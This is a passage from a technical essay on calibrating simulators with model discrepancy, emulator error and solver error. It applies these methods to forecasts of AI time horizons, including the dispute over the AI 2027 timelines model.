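A curve with that heating rate and that peak fits the earliest period closely, staying within about 0.1 of the real temperature between times 0.1 and 1. But it predicts a peak of 19.4 at time 5, when the real object has already cooled to 7.6 after peaking at 12.2 at time 2.2. The stated uncertainty is also much too small, since the true time of the peak is almost six standard deviations from the estimate.

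Little cooling happens in the early period, so the data mainly determine the heating rate. The predicted peak depends on how the simulator extends a slight bend in the curve, and the simulator wrongly assumes exponential cooling. Data from later periods bring the predicted peak closer to the truth but make the estimated heating rate worse, because the fit distorts that rate to compensate for the faulty cooling term. Even fitting to the longest period, which includes the peak, gives a peak temperature four standard deviations from the true one.

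Forecasts of AI adoption also have to predict a levelling-off from data on the rise. Early estimates of the Bass model's ceiling drift even if the model is right. The heating simulator, by contrast, fails because its equation is wrong, so more observations from the same period would only make the modeller more confident in the wrong peak. Its early fit overestimates the peak by 60%, whereas early Bass fits tend to put the ceiling too low. A modeller can therefore infer little about the size or direction of the error from a close fit to the rising phase.

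### Remedies and what they assume

A simple way to make the parameter identifiable is to define it as the value that fits best. Rui Tuo and Jeff Wu took this approach in *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models* (2015). Their L2 calibration estimates the real curve from the data and then finds the θ that minimises its squared distance from the simulator:

θ* = argmin ∫ (r(t) − η(t, θ))² dt

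They show that this is more precise than ordinary least squares when the simulator is imperfect, so it needs fewer observations. The definition works well for a tuning parameter, which has no meaning outside the simulator, but less well for a parameter that stands for something real. *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) gives a teaching example where reality is 4x + x sin(5x), the simulator is θx, and x runs from 0 to 1. The best-fitting θ is 3.57, but the slope of the real curve at zero is 4.

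Researchers often prefer Bayesian methods when they have little data, but according to *Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration* (2017), L2 calibration has no simple Bayesian version. That paper and the one on Bayesian projected calibration both offer substitutes.

Matthew Plumlee's orthogonal calibration (2017) puts a similar idea into the prior for the discrepancy. It allows only discrepancies that satisfy this condition:

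∫ δ(t) (∂η/∂θ) dt = 0

The same equation holds at the minimum of the L2 distance, where a small change in θ no longer reduces the misfit. For a straight-line trend, it means that the discrepancy averages zero and has no overall slope during the record, so the growth rate has to account for the whole trend. In the opening example, this rules out growth of 2.5 doublings a year with a rising discrepancy. That choice may be sensible, but it is assumed rather than inferred from the data.

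The method also has practical drawbacks. *Calibration of inexact computer models with heteroscedastic errors* (2019) points out that it needs the simulator's gradient, which modellers often can't obtain from a slow program. *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* found that the method took significantly longer to run than the others it compared.

Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, try to recover the physical value θₚ itself. They divide the total misfit into two parts:

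δ(t, θ) = α(t) + γ(t)(θ − θₚ)

Here α is the error that remains at the physical value, and the other term is the error from using a different value. The division works only if the modeller chooses the average of α in advance. Li and Xiong show that if this average is unknown, θₚ is unidentifiable again. For a falling ball, they choose the average using knowledge of air resistance. Without such knowledge, they set it to zero by default, either over the whole range or over the part where the simulator should be more accurate.

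The machine with friction shows how much these choices matter. With unlimited observations at efforts from 0.1 to 4, each assumption about the discrepancy implies a particular efficiency:

| Assumption about the discrepancy | Implied efficiency |
|---|---|
| Smallest possible squared size (L2) | 0.565 |
| Orthogonal to the simulator's gradient | 0.565 |
| Average of zero | 0.575 |
| Average of −0.15 | 0.65 |
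| Slope of zero at zero effort | 0.65 |

All five fit the data perfectly. Only the two that use correct information about friction give the true efficiency.

### Tests of the newest methods

*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) splits the misfit into three terms, adding one for effects that don't grow in proportion to the error in θ. In the paper's first simulated test, with 11 observations, their method's typical error in the parameter was 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the 2022 method, 0.49 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's and 0.79 for L2 calibration.

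These tests are less convincing than they look. In all five simulated examples, the true value is the midpoint of the range the method searches, so a program that always returned the midpoint would have had no error. In four of the five, the simulator also contains a squared term centred on the true value.

One example tests what happens when the assumed average of α is wrong. The true parameter value is 2, but assuming an average of zero implies a value of 1.82. The new method's estimates were still typically within about 0.01 of 2, which the paper presents as robustness. But the assumption is supposed to identify the parameter, so if the estimate doesn't match the value the assumption implies, something else must be determining it, most likely the symmetry of the example.

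The paper's test on industrial data is more informative because it involves real extrapolation. The team calibrated a simulator of heat damage to mirrors used in chipmaking, with measurements at temperatures up to 400 degrees, and then predicted how well the mirrors would reflect light after treatment at higher temperatures:

| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Share of outcomes inside the 90% intervals |
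|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal | 0.023 | 60% |
| Bayesian projected | 0.113 | 0% |
| Li and Xiong's 2026 method | 0.011 | 100% |

The orthogonal and projected methods gave fairly narrow posteriors for the parameters, but their prediction intervals missed many or all of the outcomes. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method left the parameters very uncertain, and its intervals were wide enough. This is only one data set, which the researchers altered for confidentiality, and nobody knows the true parameter values. The example does show that a method can make a parameter identifiable and still give badly overconfident forecasts.

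Two other recent approaches try to narrow the possibilities by adding structure or data. *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) limits the size of the discrepancy and makes it depend on selected intermediate variables. In an AI simulator, one such variable might be the share of research tasks that AI can do. Using it would help a forecast only while that share stayed within the range already observed.

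*Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) recommends calibrating several outputs together. If the same growth rate affects time horizons and spending on computing, a wrong value has to produce errors in both that are consistent with each other. A flexible discrepancy term can compensate for a wrong growth rate in one series, but with two series, each needs a discrepancy of the right shape. Calibrating the outputs together helps less if both depend on the same mechanism missing from the model.

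### Estimating the size of the discrepancy

All the Bayesian versions also need a prior for how large δ is and how quickly it changes. Both can be hard to estimate from the data because, as the MUCM toolkit warns, the same observations may fit either small, weakly correlated discrepancies or large, strongly correlated ones. One of its examples is a simulator of galaxy formation with 11 observations. A cosmologist gave values for the variance of the discrepancy and two correlations, and later replaced them with ranges. According to the toolkit, 11 observations will probably provide little information about these three numbers unless the prior is already precise.

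Its other example is a simulator of spot welding. Engineers made ten welds at each of 12 settings. Differences between welds at the same setting show the size of the observation error, and the remaining mismatch between the simulator and the data can help estimate the discrepancy. Testing an AI model repeatedly can separate some of the measurement noise in the same way, but nobody can rerun the history of AI to see how much progress would have varied.

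*Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) found that even when a fitting program was given the exact discrepancy curve in simulated data, it couldn't reliably determine the size and correlation length of the process that had generated the curve. Quite different pairs of values made the same curve about equally probable. An AI forecaster has to infer the curve as well, which is another reason to repeat the calibration with several sizes of discrepancy.

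### A discrepancy that accumulates

A forecast also depends on how the discrepancy behaves after the last observation. It is usually modelled as a stationary Gaussian process, which has the same typical size at every date, so its correction to the simulator soon fades. If the discrepancy has variance τ² and the observation error has variance σ², Tuo and Wu's formula for predicting a new observation at given parameter values never gives a variance above τ² + σ². The discrepancy therefore adds no more uncertainty to a forecast for 2040 than to one for 2030.

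Wilkinson, Vrettas and colleagues, in *Quantifying simulator discrepancy in discrete-time dynamical simulators*, put the discrepancy into each step of the simulation instead:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) + δ(xₜ, uₜ)

The state xₜ could be the log2 time horizon in year t, and uₜ could be outside inputs such as spending on computing. The simulator f calculates the next state. An error in one year carries into the next year's starting state, so errors can build up.

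If each year adds an independent error with variance τ², and the simulator multiplies earlier errors by λ each year, the variance after n years is:

τ²(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ^(2(n−1)))

With λ = 1, this is nτ². If λ is above one, as it could be if better AI speeds up AI research, the uncertainty grows faster. If λ is below one, as for adoption close to its ceiling, the uncertainty levels off. The following table compares the standard deviations in doublings, with τ = 0.5 throughout and no observation error:

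| Type of discrepancy | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, with a correlation length of one year and a known last value | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A new error each year, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| A new error each year, λ = 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| The same unknown error every year, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

After ten years, one standard deviation of error in the horizon is a factor of 1.4 in the stationary version and a factor of 32 in the version with the same error every year. Forecast errors for the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied kept growing as the forecasts looked further ahead, so an accumulating discrepancy seems the better default for AI capability.

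Wilkinson and colleagues give another reason to work with one-step errors. In the original framework, the discrepancy for a time series is an entire path, so a single history provides only one example. A history of 20 steps provides 20 examples of one-step errors, although measurement noise blurs them.

They also let the error depend on the state. One of their examples is a falling object in a simulator with the wrong air resistance, which is accurate at low speeds and poor at high ones. They model the error as a linear function of the state plus random noise. Because nobody observes the true state directly, the fitting program alternates between two steps:

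1. It uses the observations and its current estimate of the discrepancy to simulate many histories that the system could have followed.
2. It calculates the simulator's one-step errors in those histories and fits a regression to them, which gives a new estimate of the discrepancy.

The authors conclude that a discrepancy term that depends on the state can give significantly better forecasts than random noise alone. But a regression fitted only to observations of the falling object at low speeds would contain little information about the errors at high speeds. Similarly, fitting an AI simulator to years with little automation gives little information about its errors when automation is high.

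The method assumes that somebody has already calibrated the simulator, so it doesn't separate δ from θ. Growth of 2.5 doublings a year with a constant step error of 0.5 still fits exactly as well as growth of three doublings with no error. But the two explanations now give the same forecast, because the step error continues after the last observation instead of fading. As long as conditions stay the same, the forecaster doesn't need to know which is right.

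The distinction matters again when conditions change. Suppose the simulator's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, and computing power starts growing half as fast while the step error stays the same. The simulator without a step error now predicts 1.5 doublings a year, and the one with it predicts 1.25 + 0.5, or 1.75. To choose between them, the forecaster needs a separate measurement of how capability responds to computing power, or data from a period when computing power grew at a different rate.

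## Can emulator error be separated from model discrepancy?

Forecasters can separate emulator error from model discrepancy much more easily than they can separate discrepancy from wrong parameter values. They can measure the emulator error e at any parameter value by running the simulator there and comparing its output with the emulator's prediction. Measuring the discrepancy δ takes real-world observations, and more runs of the same simulator would provide no information about it.

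Emulator error and model discrepancy are still easy to confuse in practice, because both contribute to the gap between an emulator's prediction and a measured time horizon. A forecaster who mistakes emulator error for model discrepancy may rebuild a sound simulator, and one who makes the opposite mistake may spend weeks of computing time on simulator runs that cannot close the gap.

### Testing the emulator on held-out runs

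An emulator inevitably predicts its own training runs correctly, as mogp-emulator's *Procedure* for validation points out, so testing it takes a separate set of runs. For each of these held-out runs, the forecaster divides the emulator's error by the standard deviation s that the emulator stated in advance:

standardised error = (η(θ) − m(θ)) / s(θ)

If the stated uncertainty is right and the errors are independent and normal, two or three of 50 held-out runs should have standardised errors beyond ±2. Ten such errors would mean that s is too small, and no errors beyond ±1 would mean that it is too large. An s that is too large mostly wastes runs, but one that is too small does more harm because history matching may then discard good parameter values and never return to them. *Emulator diagnostics*, a tutorial on history matching, therefore also checks whether the emulator rules out parameter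 values that the simulator's output would have kept.

Errors at neighbouring parameter values are correlated, so looking at them one at a time can miss a fault. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, designed checks that allow for this. A standard one combines all the held-out runs into a single number:

D² = (η − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (η − m)

Here η and m are lists with one entry per held-out run, and S is the emulator's covariance matrix for them. With n held-out runs, D² should be about n. Suppose two neighbouring runs have standardised errors of +1.5 and −1.5, neither unusual on its own. If the emulator gives the two errors a correlation of 0.9, D² is 45 instead of about 2, because the simulator's output changes much more sharply between the two points than the emulator allows. If both errors were +1.5, D² would be only 2.4.

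### Rerunning the simulator at the best fit

Held-out runs across the parameter range show the emulator's typical error, but its error at the best-fitting value is often not typical, because a search for the best fit favours values where the emulator happens to err towards the data. Suppose the simulator is 2.4 doublings too high at each of 100 parameter values, and the emulator's errors there are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The most favourable of the 100 errors will usually be about one doubling, so the emulator's best fit will seem to miss the data by only 1.4 doublings.

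The remedy is to run the simulator at the best-fitting value itself. Take METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 8.32 on the log2 scale. METR's interval from January 2026, before its March correction, implies a standard deviation of about 0.54 if we treat it as symmetrical. Suppose that an emulator's closest prediction is 10.7, or about 28 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A single run at that parameter value could turn out in several ways:

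| Simulator's output | Distance from the emulator, in emulator standard deviations | Distance from the measurement, in observation standard deviations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | 4.0 | 1.4 | The emulator was wrong, and the simulator fits |
| 10.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | The emulator was right, and the simulator misses |
| 12.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | The emulator was wrong, and the simulator may fit better elsewhere |

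Even a run that returns 10.5 shows only that the simulator fails at this parameter value. Before concluding that it fails everywhere, the forecaster should add the run to the emulator, search for the best fit again and repeat until new runs agree with the emulator's predictions. Starting the search from several places also helps, in case the emulator has missed a region with a better fit. If the closest runs still miss the data by more than observation error can explain, the simulator has a discrepancy.

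Passing the test is weaker evidence. In the first section's example, the emulator predicted 7.91, the simulator gave 8.00 and the measurement was 8.32. Rerunning the simulator would reveal the emulator error of 0.09. The remaining gap of 0.32 is well within an observation error of 0.54, so the forecaster would find no fault in the simulator, even though its true discrepancy was 0.64.

### An error budget

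The implausibility measure from history matching divides the gap between prediction and data by the combined standard deviation of all the errors. For the prediction of 10.7, the gap is 2.38 doublings, and the usual limit is 3:

| Case | Emulator | Discrepancy | Observation | Total | Implausibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few runs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 2.8 | Survives |
| More runs | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 3.2 | Ruled out |
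| More runs, larger discrepancy | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.14 | 2.1 | Survives |

In the first case, the parameter value remains plausible only because the emulator is imprecise. The emulator contributes 23% of the total variance, and removing most of that is enough to rule the value out. In the last case, the value remains plausible because the forecaster has assumed a larger model discrepancy, 1.0. Even a perfect emulator and a perfect measurement would then give an implausibility of only 2.4, so no amount of computing or testing could rule the value out.

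The table assumes that the extra runs leave the prediction at 10.7, but they would probably change it, since the emulator's standard deviation was 0.4. The value is not ruled out in the second case if the prediction falls below about 10.5, which has a probability of roughly one in three. A forecaster therefore can't reliably guess the result of the extra runs from the old prediction.

Raising the discrepancy from 0.50 to 0.58 would also reverse the second verdict. The simulator would then be assumed to be typically wrong by a factor of 1.49 instead of 1.41, and nobody knows the faults of an AI simulator that precisely. The measurement matters as much. A cut of 20%, the largest that METR's March correction made to recent horizons, would lower the measurement to 8.0 and raise the first implausibility from 2.8 to 3.2, so the value would fail even with few runs.

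An error budget is most useful for deciding what to do next. If the emulator's share of the error is large, more simulator runs are the easiest improvement. Once that share is negligible, more runs can't determine whether a parameter value near the limit should be ruled out, because that depends on the measurement and the assumed discrepancy.

### Adding runs to a solar power simulator

Carmassi, Barbillon and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian calibration of a numerical code for prediction*, measured the effects of both errors on one simulator, which predicts the power from a test stand of 12 solar panels. Each run takes only 39 microseconds, so the team could calibrate the simulator directly and then repeat the calibration with an emulator built from 50 runs, as if the simulator were slow. They also tried adding ten runs to the emulator, using an algorithm to place them where they would help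 the calibration most. They did each calibration with and without a discrepancy term.

The data covered two months of hourly power measurements. In each of 100 tests, the team left out three days and predicted them from the rest:

| | Emulator, 50 runs | Emulator, 60 runs | Simulator itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, no discrepancy term | 21.8 watts | 10.9 watts | 5.1 watts |
| Typical error, with discrepancy term | 18.8 watts | 9.3 watts | 4.6 watts |
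| Outcomes inside 90% intervals, no discrepancy term | 44% | 71% | 91% |
| Outcomes inside 90% intervals, with discrepancy term | 42% | 68% | 85% |

Most of the error in the first column came from the emulator, since it disappeared when the team used the simulator itself. Ten well-placed runs removed about half of the typical error. No number of runs can reduce the error below the values in the last column. A discrepancy term helped a little in every column, but it could not compensate for a poor emulator.

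The 50-run emulators scored 0.83 and 0.90 on Q², a common summary measure that equals one for perfect predictions. These scores looked acceptable, yet the emulators' intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes, and the most probable values of some parameters shifted. Carmassi and colleagues warn that even a Q² above 0.8 doesn't guarantee a calibration as good as one with the real simulator. Standardised errors are a better check because Q² measures the size of an emulator's errors but not whether its uncertainty estimates are correct.

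The experiment also shows that error can be attributed to the wrong source. When the team calibrated the simulator without a discrepancy term, the estimated measurement error was implausibly large on physical grounds because it included the simulator's faults. Adding a discrepancy term reduced the estimate to a plausible size. Using an emulator without a discrepancy term also reduced it, which suggests that the emulator's variance accounted for part of the misfit.

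### How real data can distort an emulator

Some forecasters fit the emulator, the parameters and the discrepancy together, using both simulator runs and real observations. The observations can then change the emulator, even though they are evidence about reality and not about how the simulator behaves.

The two-run emulator from the section on Bayesian calibration shows the effect. Its runs at θ = 0 and θ = 2 gave 6 and 10, and it predicted 8 at θ = 1, with a standard deviation of 1.19. Suppose that θ = 1 is the right value and that a measurement gives 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without a discrepancy term, a joint fit has to attribute most of the gap to emulator error. It moves the estimate of the simulator's output to 9.7 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.46. If a run at θ = 1 would give 8.6, the new estimate is 2.4 standard deviations too high, whereas the emulator's original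 prediction was only half a standard deviation too low. Adding a discrepancy term with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the estimate only slightly, to 9.5.

The measurement can also change the estimate of the emulator's length scale, which describes how smoothly the output varies with θ. The combined standard deviation of the emulator and measurement errors is 1.29 with a length scale of 1 and 0.61 with a length scale of 2. A gap of two doublings is therefore about 30 times as probable under the shorter length scale, so the joint fit will shift towards a rougher, less certain emulator. If the gap is really caused by a mechanism missing from the simulator, the fit has attributed model discrepancy to the emulator.

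Bayarri, Berger and Liu (2009) treat this as a general problem in *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models*. Bayes' theorem can give a suspect source of information too much influence over the others. The modular remedy is to fit the emulator to the simulator runs alone and not let the observations alter it during calibration. Statisticians call this "cutting feedback", and according to *Better together?* (2017), the widely used program WinBUGS has a function for it.

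Wong, Storlie and Lee (2015), in *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration*, chose the modular approach for the same reason. They acknowledge that a joint fit could make the emulator more precise, but it could also bias it heavily towards reality. The gain in precision is largest when the simulator is so slow that the forecaster can run it only a few times. The gain also depends on the simulator being close to reality, and the calibration is supposed to find out whether it is.

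In its simplest form, the modular approach treats the emulator's estimated length scales and variances as exact. Carmassi and colleagues used this form and describe the result as only a rough approximation of the full posterior. They suggest that ignoring the uncertainty in these estimates may be why the 60-run emulators' intervals still contained too few outcomes. Wong and colleagues account for this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They generate new versions of both the simulator runs and the observations, and repeat the whole procedure on each.

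*Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* argues that the emulator and the discrepancy should be fitted jointly, because fitting them separately can bias predictions and loses the benefits of a full Bayesian analysis. This objection is strongest against procedures that fix the emulator and the parameters θ first and then fit the discrepancy δ to the residuals. A modular calibration can fix only the emulator first and still estimate θ and δ together.

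The balance depends largely on how many runs and observations there are. In *Fast Emulation and Modular Calibration for Simulators with Functional Response*, Hutchings, Bingham and Lawrence (2024) had 20,000 runs of a simulator of colliding metal plates but only one real experiment for each of three set-ups, and they judged that so few observations could add little to an emulator built from so many runs. AI forecasters are in a similar position, because they have only a few dozen measured horizons, with correlated errors, while a simulator that takes one second per run can produce 20,000 runs in under six hours. Modular fitting is therefore the better default for them, if they need an emulator at all.

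A modular fit doesn't stop the discrepancy from compensating for wrong parameter values. When Hutchings and colleagues calibrated a deliberately faulty simulator of falling balls, some data sets gave posteriors with several peaks, each pairing different parameter values with a different discrepancy.

### Experiments on the simulator itself

Although rerunning an unchanged simulator provides no information about δ, altering the simulator can. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, call the part of the discrepancy that such experiments can measure "internal" and the rest "external". A modeller learns about internal discrepancy by relaxing the simulator's simplifying assumptions and recording how much the output changes. Their suggestions carry over easily to AI:

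- Vary numbers that the simulator normally holds fixed, such as how easily extra work on one research task makes up for too little on another.
- Let a constant parameter drift over time, such as the growth rate of computing power.
- Add a little random noise to the simulated state at each step.
- Change the starting conditions, such as the share of research tasks that AI can do today.
- Solve the equations more precisely.

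At a given parameter value θ, the modeller draws k sets of such changes, d₁ to d_k, and runs the altered simulator with each. The average shift in the output and its variance are:

B(θ) = (1/k) Σ η(θ, dᵢ) − η(θ)

V(θ) = (1/(k − 1)) Σ (η(θ, dᵢ) − η̄(θ))²

Here η̄(θ) is the average output of the altered runs. The modeller repeats this at other parameter values and uses one average if the results are similar everywhere. Otherwise, B and V need their own small emulators. The aim is to learn how much the simplifications matter without fitting a more complicated simulator to the data.

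Goldstein and colleagues tried this on a standard predator-prey model with three parameters. They first assumed a deliberately cautious discrepancy of 15% of the output, which ruled out all but 60 of 750 runs. At each of the remaining parameter values, they varied the initial populations and let the birth and death rates change with the seasons. The resulting internal discrepancy differed greatly between parameter values and over time. Uncertainty about the initial populations contributed most early on, while the seasonal changes sometimes contributed more later. Even with an added external discrepancy of 2%, the total was well below 15%, so they could rule out more parameter values.

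These experiments also show how past errors relate to future ones, which is especially useful for forecasting. The team used the simulator's error at the first population peak to correct its prediction of the second, and the corrected forecasts were closer to the true peak and much less uncertain. However, the test was favourable because the "real" data came from a more complicated version of the same model, with different initial populations and slowly changing rates, and the experiments allowed for both differences.

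We can do a similar calculation for AI. Suppose a simulator assumes that the time horizon grows by three doublings a year, but the forecaster thinks the growth rate could shift by about 0.3 each year and that each shift would last. Simulating such shifts gives a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 1.1 doublings after three years and 2.2 after five. The two are strongly correlated, because an early shift affects both. If the measured horizon in year three is above the simulator's output, the correction for year five is:

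correction = gap in year 3 × Cov(δ₃, δ₅) / (Var(δ₃) + V_ε)

With an observation error of 0.54, a gap of one doubling raises the forecast for year five by 1.5 doublings and reduces its standard deviation from 2.2 to 1.2. With a stationary Gaussian process, the correction would fade. Which behaviour is right depends on whether the growth rate drifts, which the experiment assumes but does not test.

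External discrepancy covers whatever the modeller can't test by altering the program, such as unknown mechanisms, known ones that would take too long to add, and experiments that nobody had time to run. For example, a simulator with no term for electricity supply can't be used to estimate how much a shortage would slow AI down. Goldstein and colleagues suggest imagining a better simulator and judging how its behaviour would differ from the present one's. The usual discrepancy term adds the same error at every parameter value, which assumes that the better simulator would respond to each parameter exactly as the present one does. A forecaster might instead judge that if an increase in research spending adds two doublings in the present simulator, it would add between one and three in a better one.

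They say that the confusion between parameters and discrepancy is "not an issue" in their approach, because the modeller assesses each kind of uncertainty separately. This is true in that the method doesn't use the data to divide the misfit. But the division then depends on the modeller's judgements, including the size of each change in the experiments, and different judgements would rule out different parameter values.

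### Solver error

A simulator can also solve its equations inaccurately. The rerun test can't detect this, because a deterministic program makes the same numerical error every time, and a good emulator reproduces it.

Suppose a program should simulate growth of three doublings a year. It does so in monthly steps, and in each step adds one-twelfth of the annual rate to the current level:

(1 + 3 ln 2 / 12)¹² = 2^2.77

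The program produces only 2.77 doublings a year because it leaves out compounding within each month. After five years its result is 1.2 doublings too low, which is more than the discrepancy in most of the examples above. Halving the step gives 2.88 doublings a year. When halving the step halves the error, as it roughly does here, the modeller can estimate the exact answer by adding the last improvement again, which gives 2.99. Calibration can hide this error, because a slightly higher growth rate would fit the past equally well.

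Epoch AI's GATE is harder to solve because the solution requires finding the best investment plan as well as stepping through time. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the predictions may contain optimisation errors and become unreliable for some parameter values. It suggests changing the parameters slightly when a result looks odd, to see whether the output changes substantially. This can reveal a failed search, since neighbouring parameter values should normally give similar results. It wouldn't reveal the error in the monthly growth example, because that error varies smoothly with the parameters. Checking only the odd results also misses errors that produce a plausible forecast.

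Irregular solver errors also cause problems for the emulator. A solver that stops when its answer is close enough may make slightly different errors at neighbouring parameter values. An emulator that passes exactly through every run will then reproduce this jitter as if it were real variation in the output. Wong and colleagues allow for the jitter by adding a small random error to each simulator run, so that the emulator need not match the runs exactly.

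### Simulators with random events

Some simulators include chance events, such as the date of an algorithmic breakthrough, so their output varies from run to run. This makes a single rerun a poor test of the emulator. Suppose the emulator predicts an average output of 10.7, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and individual runs vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.6. One run at 9.8 is only 1.5 standard deviations from the prediction, which could easily be chance. If 16 runs average 9.8, the distance is 5.7 standard deviations, and the emulator is clearly wrong.

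An emulator for a stochastic simulator usually has to predict both the average and the spread of repeated runs, and either prediction can be wrong. *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators* (2019) found that the checks for deterministic emulators are not always suitable for stochastic ones. A forecaster can run the simulator repeatedly at each held-out parameter value and compare the average and spread of the results with the emulator's predictions. Fixing the random seed, which determines the program's chance events, makes every run repeatable but hides the variation that the emulator has to predict.

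Random variation belongs in the error budget as a separate term, as in the calibration of the HIV model for Uganda. More runs give a more precise estimate of its size but don't make it smaller. In the case with more runs and a discrepancy of 0.5, adding a standard deviation of 0.6 for chance events lowers the implausibility from 3.2 to 2.5, so the parameter value is no longer ruled out. If the forecaster has already allowed for chance events in the discrepancy, for example by adding noise to the simulated state, including this term would count them twice.

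## Should judgement correct a calibrated forecast?

Many forecasters change a model's output before publishing it because they know things that the model leaves out. For example, a forecaster whose model gives a median date of 2030 may publish 2032 instead if they think the model ignores a shortage of training data. Such an adjustment can correct a real fault, but it can also bring back an opinion that the data gave evidence against.

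A dispute over AI 2027 was largely about this question. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human coders in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. To support the dates, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built a predecessor of the AI Futures Model in *Timelines Forecast*. It estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning AI that can do any coding task in AI research far faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineer. In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) accepted some of the objections but rejected most in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

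### A growth curve that missed the past

The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolated METR's record of time horizons. It started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability to steady doubling, 45% to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to a slowing curve.

titotal ran the model backwards from 2025 and found that the superexponential curve matched METR's earlier horizons poorly. In the same backward run, the factor by which AI speeds up research fell below one, as if AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

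Lifland and Kokotajlo traced most of the mismatch to a bug. The program interpolated the speed-up between its 2025 value of 1.1 and the 8.5 that Lifland expected from a superhuman coder. At the halfway point, it used √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the gain above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Correcting this moved the median date nine months later and made the superexponential curve fit the past much better, although the steady curve then fit the earliest points worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo call the improved fit lucky because they had not run this check before publishing.

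titotal also objected that the superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. The reply was that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on the AI's ability and not on the date. If the starting horizon were six doublings lower, at about 14 seconds, the first doubling would take 4.5/0.9⁶ = 8.5 months, and the infinite horizon would be 85 months away.

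That answers the objection about the starting point, but it provides no evidence for the figure of 10%. Lifland's case for acceleration is conceptual. Long tasks all depend on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at one long task should improve at others too. He also estimated how hard successive doublings would be before checking what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that the curve accelerates too early, but he kept it because he found no equally simple curve that fit them better.

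### Judged dates in place of a fitted curve

The other version of the model began with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. The best AI score was then about 0.6. They drew the curve's ceiling from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with most values between 1.75 and 2.25, which gave a date in 2026. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out close to the scores AI had already reached, so the curve never reached 1.5.

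Judgement was clearly better than the unconstrained fit here. About a tenth of human attempts had scored above 1.22, so the tasks allow scores much higher than 0.6. The AI scores contained almost no information about the ceiling, just as a rising adoption curve contains little information about where adoption will stop.

But the simulation did not use the fitted date either. Each forecaster entered an 80% interval based on judgement, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland reasonably wanted more uncertainty than the fit gave, because the fit's interval reflected only the unknown ceiling. Jurkovic's interval is harder to defend because it starts before the fitted date, which both forecasters expected to be slightly too early, since early 2025 had brought no new record. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since largely agreed that the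 RE-Bench step had no point, and the newer model leaves it out.

### The case for a least-bad model

titotal's broader complaint was that the model had many parameters and little validation. In one demonstration, two curves with three parameters each fitted METR's record about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that many curves fit. They disagreed about what a reader should do next.

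titotal thinks that nobody should base life decisions on such a model, and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answers that people cannot avoid acting on some forecast. Law school, for example, costs a great deal at the start and pays off over a career, so anyone who enrols is betting that AI will not transform the profession too soon. Nor does "extreme uncertainty" settle the matter. Someone who gives AGI an equal chance in each of the next thousand years will plan differently from someone who gives some weight to the short timelines of AI company staff.

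This is a good argument for building a model and publishing it. But calling a model "least bad" only compares it with other models. It doesn't show that the model's range of dates is wide enough, or that a model with many parameters set by judgement forecasts better than a straight line.

The criticism improved the model. The developers fixed the faults that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few they found themselves. With Lifland's parameters, these fixes moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

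Lifland had already allowed for errors of this kind. In April 2025 the two versions of the model gave him medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but he published a median of 2030 because he expected the factors missing from the model to cause delay on balance. The corrected model came close to that date. This is the best evidence in the dispute for adjusting a model's output, but it is a single case, and it compares the adjustment with a better model rather than the real date.

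### An informal discrepancy term

Lifland adjusted the newer model in the same way. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in December 2025 he moved the median date for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. His main reasons were unknown errors in the model and the possibility that a shortage of data would slow progress. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

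The adjustment works like the discrepancy term δ, applied to a date instead of a time horizon. If W is the wait until the automated coder arrives and W_sim is the simulator's value for it, we can write:

log W = log W_sim + Δ

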